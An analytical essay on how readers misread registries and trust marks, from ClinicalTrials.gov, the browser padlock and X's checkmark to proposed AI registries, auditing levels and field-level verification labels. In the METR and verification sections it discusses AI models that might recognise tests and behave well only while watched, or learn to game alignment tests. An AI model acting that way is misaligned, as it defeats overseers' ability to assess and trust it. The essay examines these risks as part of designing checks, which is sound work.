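Patients searching for a stem-cell treatment that was available now would have come across these eighteen listings much more often than their tiny share of the registry's many thousands of studies suggests. The businesses also had an unusually strong reason to be listed because, as with TRUSTe's privacy seals, a listing was most useful to those who couldn't earn trust in other ways.

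Turner wants the registry's staff to check that any study needing the FDA's permission has it. That would stop some of these businesses, but perhaps not the Florida clinic. Bach notes that its procedure arguably didn't need FDA approval at the time, because the cells went back into the same patient after little processing. Charging participants has continued. In a later patient survey, *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape*, 41 people reported paying for cell therapy in a clinical trial.

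### What people think the padlock means

For decades, web browsers showed a padlock next to a site's address when the connection was encrypted, which meant that outsiders couldn't easily read or alter what passed between the user and the site. The padlock didn't mean that the site's owner was honest, and a criminal running a fake bank site could get one as easily as a real bank could.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, three Google employees, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, tested how well people understood the browser padlock. They showed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Each participant saw either the usual padlock, a "tune" icon (sliders, as on a settings menu) in its place, or no icon. Participants rated the shop's trustworthiness and said whether they would probably continue with an order. At the end, they all saw the padlock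 and chose one or more meanings for it from a list.

Only 11% chose the security of the connection alone. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site. The remaining 30% didn't choose it.

The icon also affected what people said they would do. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably have continued with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw the tune icon and 50% of those who saw no icon. The icon very likely caused the difference, because the researchers assigned it at random and the shop was otherwise identical. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their ratings, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This is weaker evidence, because people who misunderstand the padlock may be more trusting in general.

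A survey can exaggerate such effects, because asking people about security makes them look for signs of it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an older experiment in which every participant entered a banking password even after the padlock had disappeared. They also cite one in which more people entered passwords on phishing sites (imitations of real sites, made to steal information) when the sites showed signs of encryption.

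Google announced in May 2023, in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), that Chrome would replace its padlock icon for HTTPS sites with the tune icon. Google had redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but the confusion continued. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google's warning that this confusion was "not harmless", since nearly all phishing sites also displayed the padlock.

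The padlock had also become too common to be very informative. According to TechSpot, only 14% of the top million sites used encryption in 2013, but ten years later more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows did. Suppose 95% of honest sites and 99% of phishing sites have a padlock. By Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds that a site is honest by 0.96, so it should make a shopper slightly more suspicious. An AI registry could have the same problem. If nearly every hiring tool is registered, good or bad, an employer can't use the list to choose between them.

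### X's "verified" badge

Unlike the padlock, which people misread even though its meaning stayed the same, X's blue checkmark changed its meaning. Twitter, as X was then called, introduced the checkmark in 2009 for accounts it had found to be authentic and notable. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the checkmark to subscribers but kept the word "verified". Subscribers needed a confirmed phone number and a valid credit card, and the company did some checks for impersonation, but subscribers could remain anonymous. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.

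In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because it considered the checkmark deceptive. In the full decision, which a US House committee released in January, the European Commission (2026) relies on a 2023 survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues. More than half of the respondents thought the checkmark still required proof of identity.

X attacked the survey, pointing out that the sample was small and American, that three students and their supervisor had written the paper, and that they had done the work soon after the change. It also argued that heavy media coverage had since taught the average user what the checkmark meant. The objection about timing is fair, because people might have learned more over the following two years. But X, which was in a good position to find out, told the Commission that it had not researched how users understood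 the checkmark.

X had also conceded much of this point in a risk assessment from August 2023. It wrote that some users "may mistakenly interpret" a subscriber's checkmark to mean that the company had verified the person's identity, and might give such accounts too much influence over their political beliefs. X complained that using this passage against it would encourage platforms to write less in their risk assessments. It is probably right about that incentive, which AI developers also face when their filings are used in lawsuits, but the admission is no less informative for it.

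Dishonest users benefited from the confusion. Xiao and colleagues also analysed 2.85 million accounts and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies more commonly gained checkmarks after the change. The Commission describes a case in which a travel company's customer, who was missing a refund, complained on X to what looked like the company's official account. The account had a checkmark but was a fake used to try to defraud customers.

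A critic on the German legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that symbols can change meaning and that it's uncertain how users understand X's checkmark. That doubt is reasonable for the symbol but less convincing for the word "verified", which X chose to keep. The Polish regulator UKE explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the law doesn't require platforms to verify their users. A platform that hasn't verified them mustn't suggest that it has.

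X appealed the fine in February 2026, and ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US government has backed the appeal. Meanwhile, X has changed the label from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

The rule that X broke applies to the design of online platforms, so it wouldn't cover a sales brochure in which Corvane describes its tool as "registered with the EU". That description would also be true, which would make any misleading impression it gave harder to prosecute.

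### A registration logo for AI models

In one passage, McKernon and colleagues call their proposed logo for registered AI models a "stamp of approval". The name is unfortunate because the officials running the registry would not approve anything. McKernon and colleagues also compare the logo to the browser padlock, which they describe as an easy way for users to verify a site's security credentials. They published this in September 2024, sixteen months after Google announced that it would drop the padlock because so few people understood it.

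Like the padlock McKernon and colleagues compare it to, the logo would guarantee only that the developer had filed an entry. Many people would probably take it as a sign that the model was safe, especially because a government would have issued it. McKernon and colleagues propose a public education programme, but it would teach businesses about their duties and how to recognise the logo. If the programme didn't also explain what the logo doesn't guarantee, it could make the misunderstanding more common.

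The proposed duty on businesses to use only registered models would start six to twelve months after the registry opened. Fines would depend on the scale of use and, for large organisations, on turnover. The duty might be a good way to make developers register, because a phone maker that risked a fine would insist on registration before putting a model in its phones. Government inspectors then wouldn't have to find every unregistered developer.

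McKernon and colleagues cite three existing duties as precedents, but in each of them the business learns something more substantial than whether a form exists:

- Banks have to verify who their customers are, what they do and where their money comes from.
- American pharmacies must check that a controlled drug was prescribed by a licensed practitioner, and the licence shows that an authority has found the practitioner qualified.
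- American employers who use the E-Verify system check whether a worker is eligible to work in the country.

A purchasing manager who looks up an AI model in the registry, as the law would require, may think she has finished checking it. The law would require no other check, so she could easily assume that this is the one that matters.

Contracts could reduce this danger. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large customers that their models are registered. A customer could also ask for a guarantee that the statements in the entry are true. If Corvane refused, the employer would have reason to doubt the entry, much as buyers in Grossman's model doubt a claim that a seller won't guarantee.

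### Two kinds of filing in China

China's algorithm registry, in which providers assess themselves, carries a notice that filing is not endorsement.

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public also go through a separate filing, in which officials test the service before it can launch. Companies that have passed this test and companies that have only filed their algorithms can both advertise that they have "filed with the regulator", so a customer who knows that one of the procedures includes a test may assume that every company with a filing has passed it. Even a customer who knows which procedure a company completed needs to know what officials tested for. The Chinese government is mainly concerned with the content that these services produce, so a pass would be weak evidence that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice.

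It's less clear how often readers of AI registries make this mistake. The studies of the padlock and the checkmark involved shoppers and social media users, and a company's lawyers may read a registry more carefully than a shopper reads an address bar. But the IMA, a specialist watchdog, listed DWP's own description of its fraud model among the assurances it had received from others. Professionals can therefore make the mistake too, though one case doesn't show how common it is.

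### Missing entries and long reports

Readers who don't find something in a registry may conclude that it doesn't exist. Legislators could have concluded this from California's first inventory, which contained no high-risk systems. Even good registries have gaps. *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* explains that the site doesn't include every study in the United States, because the law doesn't require researchers to register all of them.

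Large platforms must keep a public repository of the adverts they show. Fabbri describes a study by a French research institute that compared X's repository with the adverts a sample of French users saw in 2023 and 2024. The repository contained only 58% of those adverts. If a researcher found 580 adverts for a product in the repository, X might therefore have shown about 1,000.

Even that correction could be wrong, because the missing adverts probably weren't a random selection. The Commission thought many had disappeared from the repository when X suspended the advertiser's account or the advertiser deleted it. Fraudulent advertisers are especially likely to lose or abandon their accounts, so someone searching the repository for scams might miss more than 42% of them. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) adds that some of the information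 in the repository was incorrect.

The same reasoning applies to AI registries. An official who reads on the EU's pilot site that the database offers "a comprehensive view" has little reason to wonder what is missing. To estimate how much is missing, she would need a separate sample, as the French researchers had. She could, for example, ask a few hundred employers which hiring tools they use and look up each one in the database.

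Readers can also give a company too much credit for disclosing a lot. A full entry is an encouraging sign if companies can't lie, as in Grossman's model, but without checks it may show only that the company has a large legal department. An investor who treats a transparency score as a safety rating may favour a company that has candidly described a dangerous model.

Google's padlock study includes a small example of this effect. After rating the shop, participants saw the connection details that appear when a user clicks the icon. They then rated the shop again and were more willing to buy from it, including those who had seen no padlock. Technical details such as the site's security certificate reassured people, although many didn't understand what a certificate was and none of the details showed whether the shop would deliver the goods.

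Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If Corvane reports three incidents and its rival reports none, a buyer may conclude that Corvane's tool is more dangerous, when Corvane may have looked harder for incidents.

### Whether disclaimers help

A registry's managers can answer most of these worries by pointing to a disclaimer. In a factsheet about ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine warns that the federal government hasn't necessarily evaluated the studies on the site. Patients could also find a disclaimer before the Florida injections. An archived 2013 copy of the registry's *About This Site* page links to one, but readers had to click the link to read it.

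Many readers won't click through to an explanation. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues told participants to click wherever they would normally go to learn more about the shop's security, only half of those who saw the padlock clicked on it, and 40% of those who saw the tune icon clicked on that. The share is presumably much lower in ordinary life, where nobody tells people to look for information. On X, the explanation of the checkmark was three clicks and a pop-up away from the main feed. The Commission concluded that the explanation didn't remedy the deception, and cited the share of people in the survey who misunderstood the checkmark. That share shows that publishing an explanation isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people who read the explanation stayed confused.

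Google's survey allows a rough test of what happens when people do see an explanation, because every participant saw the panel with the words "connection is secure" before answering the final question about the padlock's meaning. Only 11% gave the correct answer and no other. The test is rough because the survey didn't ask the question before showing the panel, so the panel may have helped a few people. The panel also described only what was secure, so a blunter text, such as "This does not mean that the shop is honest", might have worked better.

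Disclaimers also get lost when other websites copy the data. PlainTrial, which republishes entries from ClinicalTrials.gov, wrote its own *Disclaimer* warning patients that a listing doesn't mean a study is safe or effective for them. The operator of a website that compares hiring tools could instead import the "tested for bias" field from an AI registry, turn each "yes" into a green tick, and omit the registry's disclaimer. The tick would look like a test result to visitors, even though Corvane had only typed "yes" into a form.

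Registry staff could make this mistake less likely by attaching the warning to each claim instead of to the whole site. The field for bias testing might read "Statement by Corvane, not checked", and the downloadable data could include the same words. X and Google both eventually changed the mark itself instead of adding to the explanation behind it, which suggests that the mark matters more than the explanation. Staff should still test the wording on employers before adopting it, because the extra detail in Google's panel, though accurate, made people more trusting.

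## Ways to verify claims and what they cost

Registry staff could prevent many of these misreadings by checking more of what companies file. But extra checks have drawbacks, and there is a good case against adding them.

### The case against checking

If a government ordered its AI registry to verify every listed claim, the registry would need people who can judge AI tests, and such people are scarce and expensive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the lightest audit they propose for a frontier AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Corvane's tool for ranking job applicants would need a much simpler check, but a small firm might still stop selling a useful product if it had to pay for that check.

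Checks also take time. If Corvane updates its tool every month and an audit takes three months, the findings will be about a version that nobody uses any more. If Corvane has to wait for the audit before it files, employers will keep using the old version, even if the new one is fairer.

Verification can also put a company's secrets at risk. The evidence that would settle a claim is often what the company most wants to protect, such as its training data or a list of known weaknesses. Each outsider who gets a copy is another person a thief could bribe or hack.

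The most serious worry is that an audit could lead employers to trust false claims. An auditor whom Corvane chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because Corvane also decides who gets next year's contract. An employer who would have ignored an unchecked claim may rely on it once someone has "audited" it, and would then be worse off than with a list that openly checks nothing.

These objections are strong against a rule that requires a full audit of every claim before publication, but weaker against less demanding checks. Staff can publish an entry at once and check it later, check only some entries, or look at sensitive evidence on the company's premises without taking a copy.

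### Checking a random sample

Suppose a registry has 1,000 entries and 50 of them (5%) contain a false claim. The staff pick 60 entries at random and check each one well enough to catch any falsehood. Each pick has a 95% chance of being accurate, so the chance that all 60 are accurate is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The staff therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. (The exact figure is nearly 96%, because they never pick the same entry twice.)

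If each check takes two days, one employee would need about half a year to check the sample and about nine years to check the whole list.

The sample shows that the registry has a problem but does little to fix it, because on average the staff will find three of the 50 false entries. It also gives them only a rough estimate of the problem's size. If three of the 60 sampled entries are false, the share in the whole registry could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

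The sample is also unlikely to catch a dishonest filer, since each entry has only a 6% chance of being included. To deter a filer that cares only about money, the penalty must exceed about 17 times the gain from a false filing (the gain divided by 0.06).

| Entries checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of 50 false entries | Chance that a given filer faces a check | Penalty needed to deter a lie |
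|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 50 times the gain |
| 60 | 95% | 6% | 17 times the gain |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 20% | 5 times the gain |
| 500 | Almost certain | 50% | Twice the gain |

These figures assume that a check never misses a false entry. If staff catch only half of the false entries they check, 60 checks have about a 78% chance of finding at least one, and the penalty must exceed 33 times the gain.

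The fines needed to deter small lies are realistic. For a vendor that saves $5,000 by inventing a bias test, the fine would have to be about $83,000. But for the frontier developer that gained $2.1 million in the earlier example, it would have to be $35 million, far above California's maximum. However, there are so few large frontier developers that officials could check every one.

Staff can find more false entries with the same 60 checks by targeting some of them. Suppose software that looks for contradictions flags 200 of the 1,000 entries, including 40 of the 50 false ones. If staff check 40 of the flagged entries and a random 20 of the others, they can expect to find about eight false entries instead of three. The penalty needed to deter a flagged filer falls to five times the gain, but rises to 40 times for the others. The 20 random checks are still worth keeping because without them,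 a filer that avoids obvious contradictions would face no risk, and staff could not estimate how many false entries the software misses.

### Registries that check contents

Some older registries already check what filers tell them. The strictest is probably the US Federal Select Agent program, whose inspectors visit laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins. A registration lasts at most three years, and the FBI screens each person who will have access to the materials. The program can be this strict because it covers only about 230 organisations. Inspectors can also see much of what they need to check, such as freezers, locks and logbooks.

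Even so, inspectors have missed serious problems. In 2014 a government scientist found six old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room near Washington, in a laboratory that had no permission to keep them. Inspectors who compare a laboratory with its own filing are unlikely to find something that isn't in the filing. A year later the US Army discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a registered Army site, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. Dugway's staff had tried to kill the spores, and both they and the laboratories that received the samples believed the treatment had worked. An inspector who had read Dugway's procedures would still have needed to test the samples to find out that the spores were alive.

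The European Chemicals Agency handles far more filings. McKernon and colleagues explain that the EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year, and to supply safety and toxicity data. The agency uses software to check that each dossier is complete. In 2016 it added a check by staff, because some companies had got past the software by filling required fields with text that didn't answer the question.

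The agency also examines the contents of some dossiers. The law originally required it to examine at least 5% of them, and the European Commission raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from roughly three quarters of the dossiers it examined. This suggests that many deficient dossiers had passed a completeness check, though the proportion can't be applied to all dossiers because the agency chooses many of those it examines on suspicion.

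In these examinations, the agency's scientists mostly read summaries of studies that companies have submitted, and don't repeat the experiments. When they find a gap they ask for more data, which can take years to produce, and the company can normally keep selling the chemical meanwhile. Letting sales continue answers the objection about delay, but it leaves the public exposed to a chemical that nobody has properly tested.

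Companies House, which keeps Britain's register of more than five million companies, shows what can happen without such checks. Until 2024 its staff had little power to refuse a properly completed form. In 2013 a businessman called Kevin Brewer registered a company with Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for the register, as a director. He did it to show how easy it was, and told Cable about it. He later used other politicians' names too. The government prosecuted him, and in 2018 he had to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs. This was reportedly the first successful prosecution of its kind, so prosecution had done little to catch people who didn't report themselves. In the same year the campaign group Global Witness counted about 4,000 company owners listed on the register as under two years old.

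Since March 2024, staff at Companies House, the UK's company register, have been able to question or reject a filing, demand evidence, and remove false information. To help pay for the work, the government raised the fee for setting up a company online from £12 to £50. In November 2025 identity checks became compulsory for new directors, and existing directors had a year to comply. The government expected the rule to cover six to seven million people.

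The identity checks should stop most joke filings and many that use stolen names. But they show only that a director is a real person, and a criminal can pay a real person to sign. Some people prove their identity through an accountant or another agent they pay, which again raises the concern about who chooses the checker. The staff still don't audit the accounts that companies file.

In these three registries, the checks become shallower as the number of filers grows. A registry of large frontier developers would have even fewer entries than the list of laboratories, so its staff could reasonably inspect every company. A national registry of hiring tools would be more like the chemicals register, with an identity check for every filer and a closer review of a sample.

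An official could inspect Corvane with a day's notice, ask an engineer to open the files from the March bias test, and count the applicants. This would take an afternoon, and no data would leave the building. The official would find out if the test had been invented, but would probably miss a badly designed test unless they knew some statistics.

### Auditors and who pays them

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for the worry about auditors paid by the companies they examine. Many factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of a sample of 473 factories. The regulator assigned these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated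 some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The researchers made several changes at once, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed to the improvement. An AI audit is also less clear-cut than a pollution reading, which a second engineer can repeat in an hour. Still, the experiment suggests that the objection about false comfort is correct and that a regulator can address the problem. An AI registry could charge every filer a fee, choose the auditors itself, and pay someone to redo a few of their checks.

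### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Accountants state how much checking they have done, and Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ in how long auditors stay, what they can see, and whether they accept the company's claims without checking them. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI developers.

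| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
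| 3: high | Several years; all models, and any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

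An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure and that customers are using the same model the auditor examined. That last check partly deals with the problem of entries going out of date.

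Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. The fourth is meant for cases like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

Lower-level audits are cheap for the companies concerned. A first-level audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.1% of that revenue. The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection than the price, and money alone won't fix it quickly.

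An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its own staff use. Or it may guard the chatbot carefully but keep the model weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without its safeguards. They therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. Model registries fit this approach badly because they have one entry per product.

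The proposal's rules on independence get stricter at each level, but the company can pay its own auditor until the third. Given the Gujarat experiment, this seems the wrong way round, since first-level auditors rely most on the company's statements and have the least chance of noticing a lie. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on new ways of paying auditors, and for a public body to oversee them. Several of the authors work for organisations that already carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand. Their recommendations therefore call for some caution, though these authors also know better than most people what an assessment can miss.

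### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the work closest to these audits. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. In one section, Anthropic argued that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more access in earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff could interview Anthropic employees and read the company's internal review. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026)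 saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or black out any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has suppressed other reviews. In New York City, some employers paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to post them.

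Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The argument from limited capability will stop holding as models improve, so anyone relying on it needs to know when models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

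They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Bayes' rule shows how someone can reasonably accept a conclusion and reject the case for it. Suppose Anthropic's methods would lead it to report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk was low, and 80% of the time if it was high. Someone who was 80% confident that the risk was low before reading the report should be about 83% confident afterwards. Almost all of that confidence comes from other evidence, such as what the models can and can't do.

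Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the weaknesses, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. METR (2026) had made this its main point of disagreement with Anthropic in the March review.

A registry that recorded only "independently reviewed: risk low" would be accurate but omit nearly everything useful in METR's findings. A reader also needs to know that the reviewers saw one document and didn't think its methods were good enough.

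### When the best evidence is secret

METR soon got much better access. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do, and that this raised questions about their independence. The concern is fair, because evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do, and the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Evaluators who stay outside, though, have to trust the information the company sends them.

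In November METR published two assessments, based on extensive private data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. An evaluator would struggle to support this kind of disagreement from public documents alone.

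But readers can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

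So an auditor can examine secrets without publishing them, which answers much of the objection about secrecy. Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the company's. This is an improvement if the auditor is competent and independent, but it makes both qualities more important. METR's terms seem a sensible minimum, because a reader who knows that key evidence is missing can at least discount the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, includes a similar statement that no removed information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

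Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. Financial auditors can keep a client's records private because accountants have already agreed in public on what counts as revenue. There is no such agreement about AI risk, and it will be hard for people to reach one if they can't see the evidence.

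### Claims that are cheap to check and claims nobody can settle

Cotra also thinks people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She is right about the hardest claims, but most fields in a registry are much easier to verify.

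| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's legal name and address | Look it up in a company register | Very little |
| The release date | Compare public announcements | Which version came out that day |
| A bias test took place | See the dated report and the data files | Whether the company ran other tests with worse results |
| The computing power used in training | Examine hardware and billing records | Any training that the records leave out |
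| The tool shortlists women as often as men | Repeat the test | Other groups and later versions |
| The model can't help with a serious cyberattack | Have experts try for weeks or months | Whether better experts would have succeeded |
| The model won't undermine human control | No settled method | Nearly everything |

Many registries don't check even the first three claims, though staff could check them for almost every entry in a few hours each, and much of the work needs no knowledge of AI.

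The claims near the bottom of the table are harder to verify, partly because they are claims that something never happens. Testers can prove that a model can help with cyberattacks by using it to carry one out, but if they keep failing, it may be because they weren't skilful enough.

More tests help up to a point. If a model behaves well in 300 random trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such cases. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 incidents daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That may be affordable with automated tests, but the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If it can tell the difference, three million good results may show only that it behaves well when it's being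 tested. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but Cotra warns that training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

A registry can make verification easier by asking for narrower claims. A company that writes "our model is safe" gives an inspector nothing specific to check. If the form instead asks which tests the company ran, on which version, on what date, and how many it ran in total, the inspector can compare each answer with a record. An expert could then use these answers to help judge whether the model is safe, though they wouldn't settle the question.

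Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read and may neglect what matters most for risk. A registry with verified addresses and release dates could look very thorough but contain little information about the models.

### Labels for individual fields

A label on each field would help readers notice this. It would state who checked the claim, when, how, and for which version. Part of Corvane's entry might look like this:

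| Corvane's claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Registered office in Leeds | Registry staff matched this to the company register, 3 February 2027 |
| Tested version 4 for bias in March 2026 | Registry staff saw the dated report and data files, 10 February 2027 |
| No significant differences found | Not checked |
| Version 4 shortlists women at 92% of the rate for men | An auditor chosen and paid by the registry repeated the test, 20 April 2027 |
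| Suitable for all types of employer | Not checked |

An employer can see from this that the bias test took place and that one of its results holds up, but that nobody has examined Corvane's broader conclusion. The labels also address much of the worry that weak checks give false comfort, since they show how little such a check covered and who paid for it.

The label needs to expire, so when Corvane releases version 5, the software should change the label on the last test to "Checked for an earlier version". Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Registry staff should also publish failed checks, because readers won't learn which companies made false claims if staff quietly delete them.

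Labels could also help dishonest companies. If Corvane notices that staff always check addresses and never check test results, it knows it can safely lie about test results. Staff can prevent this by picking some of the fields to check at random after the company has filed, so that companies can't use past labels to predict what will be checked next.

The label "Not checked" would be a little misleading for some claims, because it suggests that the registry's staff could have checked them with more time or money. If a developer writes that its model will never act against human instructions, a more accurate label would be "No accepted way to check this".
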